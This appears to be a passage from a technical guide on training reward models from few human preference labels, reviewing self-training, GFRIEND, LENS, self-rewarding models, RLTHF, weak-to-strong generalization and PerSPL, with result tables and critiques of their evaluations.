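WorldPM shows that further pretraining can improve results with one judge and worsen them with another. Wang, Lin and colleagues used checkpoints of the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 responses. Later checkpoints picked shorter responses. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value conciseness, results improved until the model had trained on about 10 million forum pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favor long answers, results were best at 600,000 pairs.

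GRAM's baselines show a similar conflict between test results. Without pretraining on unlabelled responses, the version that predicts a letter scored 80.0% on RewardBench, against 74.1% for the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model did better on held-out comparisons from the dataset that supplied the labels, with 69.3% against 66.8%. Wang, Gan and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model overfits. It may also have learned preferences particular to the dataset's raters, which a developer serving the same people would want to keep.

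Before relying on a prompted judge, a developer can check it against a few hundred comparisons labeled by the intended raters, which will reveal a serious mismatch. If the judge matches 70% of 300 labels, the margin of error is about five points. Where two raters agree 73% of the time, such a judge predicts a rater's label nearly as well as another rater would. If it matches only 55%, its benchmark score is of little use for that task, and the developer needs labels from these raters to train a model on their preferences.

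## Using a few human labels to produce many machine labels

A developer with only a few labels from the intended raters can train a model on those labels and use it to label more pairs. This works best when people keep correcting the results. In one experiment, a reward model that repeatedly relabelled its own training data stayed near 75% accuracy for five rounds. It reached 88% when the researchers also supplied human labels for about 5% of the pairs, chosen because their machine labels were probably wrong.

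### One round of self-training

The basic method, self-training, has four steps:

1. Train a seed model on the human labels.
2. Use it to label new pairs.
3. Keep the labels it is most confident about.
4. Train a new model on the human labels and the kept machine labels, then repeat.

Suppose a seed model trained on 2,000 human labels ranks 70% of all pairs correctly, with 85% accuracy on the half where its confidence is highest and 55% on the other half. If it labels 20,000 new pairs and the developer keeps the 10,000 with the highest confidence, 1,500 of the kept labels are wrong, a flip rate of 15%. Keeping all 20,000 would double the flip rate to 30%.

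The near-tie calculation overstates the value of the machine labels because it assumes independent errors. By that calculation, 10,000 labels with 15% random flips are equivalent to 4,900 clean ones, more than twice the 2,000 the developer paid for, yet the seed model's only information about these raters came from those 2,000. A rater who clicks on the wrong response will probably choose correctly on the next similar pair, but a model gives similar pairs similar scores, so it repeats its mistakes.

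For example, suppose that 1,200 of the kept pairs match a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and that the seed model mislabels 1,000 of them. The other 8,800 pairs contain only 500 errors, so the overall flip rate is still 15%. But 83% of the labels on the first 1,200 pairs are wrong, so the new model will learn to prefer confident wrong answers. The confidence filter doesn't remove these labels because the seed model gave them high confidence. These systematic errors don't average out, and the next round will probably add more.

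The new model can improve on the seed model only on pairs where the two disagree. If they disagree on a share m of pairs, and the new model is right on a share r of those, its accuracy changes by

m × r − m × (1 − r) = m(2r − 1).

A new model that copies the seed model exactly is no more accurate than the seed model. If its labels differ from the seed model's on 10% of pairs and are correct on 65% of those, its accuracy is 73%, compared with 70% for the seed model.

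The new model can usefully disagree with the seed model for two reasons. Some of the seed model's errors come from quirks of individual training labels, and these errors partly cancel when the new model learns from many similar pairs. The new model can also pick up additional cues. For example, if the seed model recognizes rude answers only by their insults, some of the answers it marks as rude will also be sarcastic or curt, and the new model can learn to recognize those features in answers without insults.

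### Three rounds from 43,750 labels

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on about 700,000 pairs from eight public preference datasets. They started the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 175,000 labels and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 43,750. In each round they kept machine labels with a predicted probability of at least 80%. For Gemma, about 135,000 labels met this threshold in the first round and 228,000 in the third. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

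| Stage | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Seed labels only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Trained on all the original labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

Three rounds closed 88% of the gap between the seed labels and the full set for Llama 3, and 76% for Gemma. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

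The apparent sixteenfold reduction in labels for Llama 3 overstates what self-training achieved. He et al. chose a seed set of one-sixteenth of the labels because starting with a quarter (about 175,000) left little room for improvement. Ordinary training on that quarter might therefore have come close to the full-data result, which would make the reduction closer to fourfold. The seed labels were also not all human, since the mixture includes UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI.

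Gemma's results on the hard chat questions show a mistake passing from the seed labels to the model, and then to the labels the model produced. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 36% after training on the seed labels and was still 36% after three rounds of self-training. Training on all the original labels gave only 37.5%, so the labels seem to have caused the problem, probably by favoring long answers. Llama 3 also began self-training below chance, at 41%, but rose to 59%. A more capable starting model can apparently correct some of the seed model's errors, though He and colleagues acknowledge that a poor seed model could spread them.

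### Expanding the pairs that people labelled

A developer can extract more training examples from pairs that humans have already labelled. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) does this by training a language model to write reasoned judgements of two responses. For each labelled pair, the model writes several judgements without knowing which response the label favors. *GFRIEND* then sorts the judgements by whether they match the label and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the matching ones.

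If two of five judgements match the human label and three don't, combining each match with each mismatch gives six training examples. A pair on which all five judgements agree gives none. The method therefore concentrates on pairs the model judges inconsistently, which may also be the ones people label least reliably. If the human label is wrong, all six examples are reversed.

GFRIEND also gives more weight to judgements the model wrote with high confidence, measured by how predictable the text was to the model. With the paper's example settings and a scaling constant of 1, a confident match paired with a confident mismatch counts almost twice as much as two unconfident judgements. But predictable text can be wrong, so this weighting can also give more weight to fluent mistakes.

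The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 3,000 pairs from a general dataset and a separate version on 3,000 medical pairs.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompted | 65.0% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, 3,000 pairs | 61.2% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 68.0% |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
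| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

GFRIEND improved considerably on the model it started from, but the ordinary reward model is a weak baseline. The baseline scored below chance on two tests, which suggests a problem with its training rather than just a shortage of labels. For comparison, the reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on 8,677 HelpSteer2 comparisons scored 84.3% on RewardBench. GFRIEND's two-point lead over GPT-4o on medical pairs is within the margin of error if the test used the 500 pairs set aside for validation. Zhao and colleagues selected their 3,000 general pairs for quality from a curated set of 80,000, so 3,000 newly collected labels might not work as well.

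*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that creates artificial preference pairs without generating text. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent responses. A small network learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct the original from them. LENS then adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers and reconstructs an embedding from the result, which represents an artificial response similar to the real one. LENS labels artificial versions of the preferred response as better than artificial versions of the rejected one.

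Tao, Du and Li prove that the quality gap between two artificial responses is at least the original gap minus an error that grows with the noise and the reconstruction error. A preference therefore keeps its direction when the original gap is larger than this error, but near-ties can reverse. The proof doesn't protect against wrong human labels. If 170 of 1,000 labels are wrong, expanding the set eightfold produces about 1,360 wrong labels among 8,000.

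The LENS experiments used 1,000 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and another 1,000 from OpenAI's summarization data. Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and a Skywork reward model supplied the gold score. Expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20 on HH-RLHF and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. Generating and labelling new text gave scores of at most 1.93 and 1.23. LENS was also faster, taking 0.4 hours in total instead of 5.2.

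The artificial pairs contain no new human judgements, so the gain must come from how the reward model learns from the old ones. The pairs probably help by pushing the model to give similar responses similar scores, which prevents it from memorizing 1,000 individual labels. Adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly helped, so learning which variations are realistic seems to matter.

### Self-rewarding models and repeated rounds

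In 2024, researchers began to use the same model as both policy and judge. *Language Models as Continuous Self-Evolving Data Engineers* (2024) describes self-rewarding models, in which a language model scores its own responses and trains on the results with DPO, so both its answers and judgements can improve. Self-taught evaluators, also from 2024, train a judge on artificial pairs in which one response is known to be worse, such as an answer to a deliberately altered prompt. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) attempts to improve a model from prompts alone, without correct answers or an external reward model.

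*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that additional rounds of self-training on similar data soon help less and can even lower accuracy. The method starts with 15% of a dataset's labels and checks the reward model's predictions before each round. It first looks for pairs in which the model gives one response more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. If too few pairs pass, it looks for pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 30 percentage points. If too few pass that test as well, training stops.

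The reported average improvement over the seed models is 7.88%, with final results close to those of training on all the labels. But Shen and colleagues came close to full-label accuracy on HH-RLHF with only 10% to 25% of the labels, so a 15% seed set may have come near that result on this dataset without any self-training.

Tao, Du and Li tested both approaches with 1,000 seed pairs. On HH-RLHF, expanding the data eightfold raised the gold score from 1.49 to 1.77 with self-rewarding labels and to 1.63 with the method from Huang and colleagues. On summaries, the Huang method reached 0.79 with four times the data but fell to 0.75 with eight times. A third method, which preferred whichever response the model assigned a higher probability, ended below its starting score on both datasets.

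Self-rewarding models write the responses they score, so each round of training can reinforce a quirk such as a preference for long answers. Using a fixed pool of responses limits this reinforcement.

### Sending the likely errors to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order by starting with machine labels and using people to correct them. GPT-4o labels every pair according to written criteria. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then rank the training pairs by how far the model scores the labelled winner above the loser.

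Pairs at the top of the ranking have labels that fit the overall pattern, so the method keeps those labels. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly favors the labelled loser, and the method reverses the labels automatically. People label the pairs just above these, where errors are common but the reward model is less certain. The method then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and uses its ranking to choose which pairs people label next.

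A few corrections would have little effect by themselves. Suppose GPT-4o has mislabelled 500 similar pairs and people correct 100 of them. The 400 remaining errors still outnumber the corrections four to one. The method therefore includes each human label four times in the training data, which brings the corrections up to 400 as well. It also leaves out many of the doubtful machine labels, so that the corrections outnumber the errors.

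The researchers tested each part over five rounds, with human labels for about 1% of the full dataset in each round. For this test, they used the weaker GPT-4o mini to produce the first labels.

| Dataset | Start | No human labels | Human labels, without repetition or removal | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 75.0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 74.7% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 83.7% |

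Without human labels, five rounds of self-training changed almost nothing, because GPT-4o mini had already labelled all the data and later rounds only reworked those labels. Llama 3 made large gains in the experiment by He and colleagues because it started with labels for only a small part of the data and had many new pairs to learn from.

The main experiment started from GPT-4o's labels and used human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the summary data (about 6,500 pairs). The final reward models, trained on the full relabelled datasets, reached 91.8% and 89.6% respectively. The researchers also trained policies on each set of labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' answers with those of the model before preference training.

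| Labels used to train the policy | HH-RLHF win rate | Reddit summaries win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling, by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, both differences are about twice their standard error, but the standard errors don't include the variation from training the policies again.

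The "human" labels in the last two rows have a more serious problem. The researchers took them from the original datasets instead of collecting new ones, then trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data). They treated the result as the truth in all their experiments, which explains how a reward model could match 91.8% of HH-RLHF's labels when rater errors should limit even a perfect one to about 75%.

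The correction makes the 6% figure too optimistic. Each corrected label reflects what a reward model learned from the entire human-labelled dataset, so the experiment also used information from the other 94% of the labels. Corrected labels are also easier for another reward model to learn, because they no longer contain the choices that are hard for a reward model to predict. With real raters who err 16% to 24.5% of the time, the near-tie calculation suggests that the same information would take 2.2 to 3.8 times as many labels, or about 13% to 23% of HH-RLHF. Raters would probably make more errors on pairs selected for difficulty.

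The comparison with random pairs is more convincing because both methods used the same kind of labels. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on summaries. This advantage comes partly from repeating the human labels and removing doubtful ones, not just from choosing the right pairs.

### A strong model taught by a weaker one

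In self-training, the model producing the labels is usually about as capable as the one learning from them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the student is much stronger, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

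(student − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In training a reward model for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10%. For example, if the weak model is 65% accurate and the strong model would reach 75% with true labels, a student that recovers 10% of the gap is 66% accurate.

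By the disagreement formula, such a student must either rarely disagree with its weak teacher or often be wrong when it does. To gain five points instead of one, it could disagree with the teacher on 20% of pairs and be right on 62.5% of those. A student that disagrees on only 2% of pairs can't gain more than two points. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives a similar connection between the student's improvement and its disagreement with the teacher.

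By the same measure, He and colleagues' Llama 3 model recovered 88% of its gap, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Llama 3 kept training on its 43,750 original labels in every round, whereas the weak-to-strong student had only the weak model's labels. RewardBench also tests general knowledge, which a strong model already has. That knowledge helps less in predicting raters' tastes.

Success on one dataset may also not carry over to another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same design to reward models and tests them under a shift in preferences. This test matters for machine labels because a student that has learned its teacher's biases can do well on data where those biases match the raters' choices.

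### Tests on real people's votes

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from human labels. It predicts individual people's preferences from a few labels each. The method first learns from a person's comparisons, then labels single responses as good or bad for that person and keeps the high-confidence labels. The test uses held-out comparisons by the same people.

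Labelling single responses is difficult because a Bradley-Terry reward model only determines differences between scores for the same prompt. It might score two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but a single cutoff would label the worse response to the first prompt as good and the better response to the second as bad. PerSPL adds a penalty that keeps the average score of each labelled pair near zero, which shifts the scores in both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5.

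The penalty determined whether machine labels helped. With 100 labels from each of 20 people on the summary data, machine labels raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7%. Without the penalty, training on machine labels lowered accuracy to 63.7%. With 150 labels per person, machine labels raised accuracy from 69.1% to 70.9%. For new people with 50 labels each, they added 0.6 points in one setting and nothing in the other.

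The method also did well on votes from Chatbot Arena, where 25 labels per person gave 83.0% accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the starting model, a Skywork reward model that scored 80.3% before any personalization. The remaining 2.7 points combine the effects of personal and machine labels, and results varied by about three points between runs.

In a test with simulated users and 20% of labels flipped at random, machine labels raised accuracy by 3.2 points, from 81.5% to 84.7%. The gain fell to 0.7 points when all the unlabelled responses came from language models absent from the labelled data. Self-training can therefore average out some random errors, but it helps less when the new responses differ from the ones people judged.

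The accuracy figures in the next table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels used | Final result | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, He and colleagues | 43,750, some from AI | 84.2% on RewardBench | Existing benchmark |
| GFRIEND | 3,000 | 80.4% on RewardBench | Existing benchmark |
| LENS | 1,000 | Gold score of 2.20, up from 1.43 | Reward model |
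| RLTHF | About 9,700 | 91.8% on HH-RLHF | Human labels, 25% of them reversed by a reward model |
| PerSPL | 25 per person | 83.0% on Chatbot Arena | Held-out votes by the same people |

People did not compare the finished models' responses in any of these experiments. LENS used a reward model as the judge for its main results and GPT-4 for a further test, in which it beat text-based synthesis 61% to 39%. RLTHF's win rates depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. In the experiments by He and colleagues, self-training raised a policy's MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-4, from 1.76 to 2.29 out of 10. A machine judge may share the biases that produced the training labels, and would then give higher scores to a model that had learned those biases.

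A developer can check machine labels by having people relabel a random sample of the ones that passed the confidence filter. If raters err 16% of the time, they will disagree with perfect machine labels on 16% of pairs, and with labels that have a 15% flip rate on about 26%. A sample of 500 pairs estimates the machine labels' flip rate to within about six points. Like agreement between raters, this check can't detect a bias that the raters and the machine labels share.
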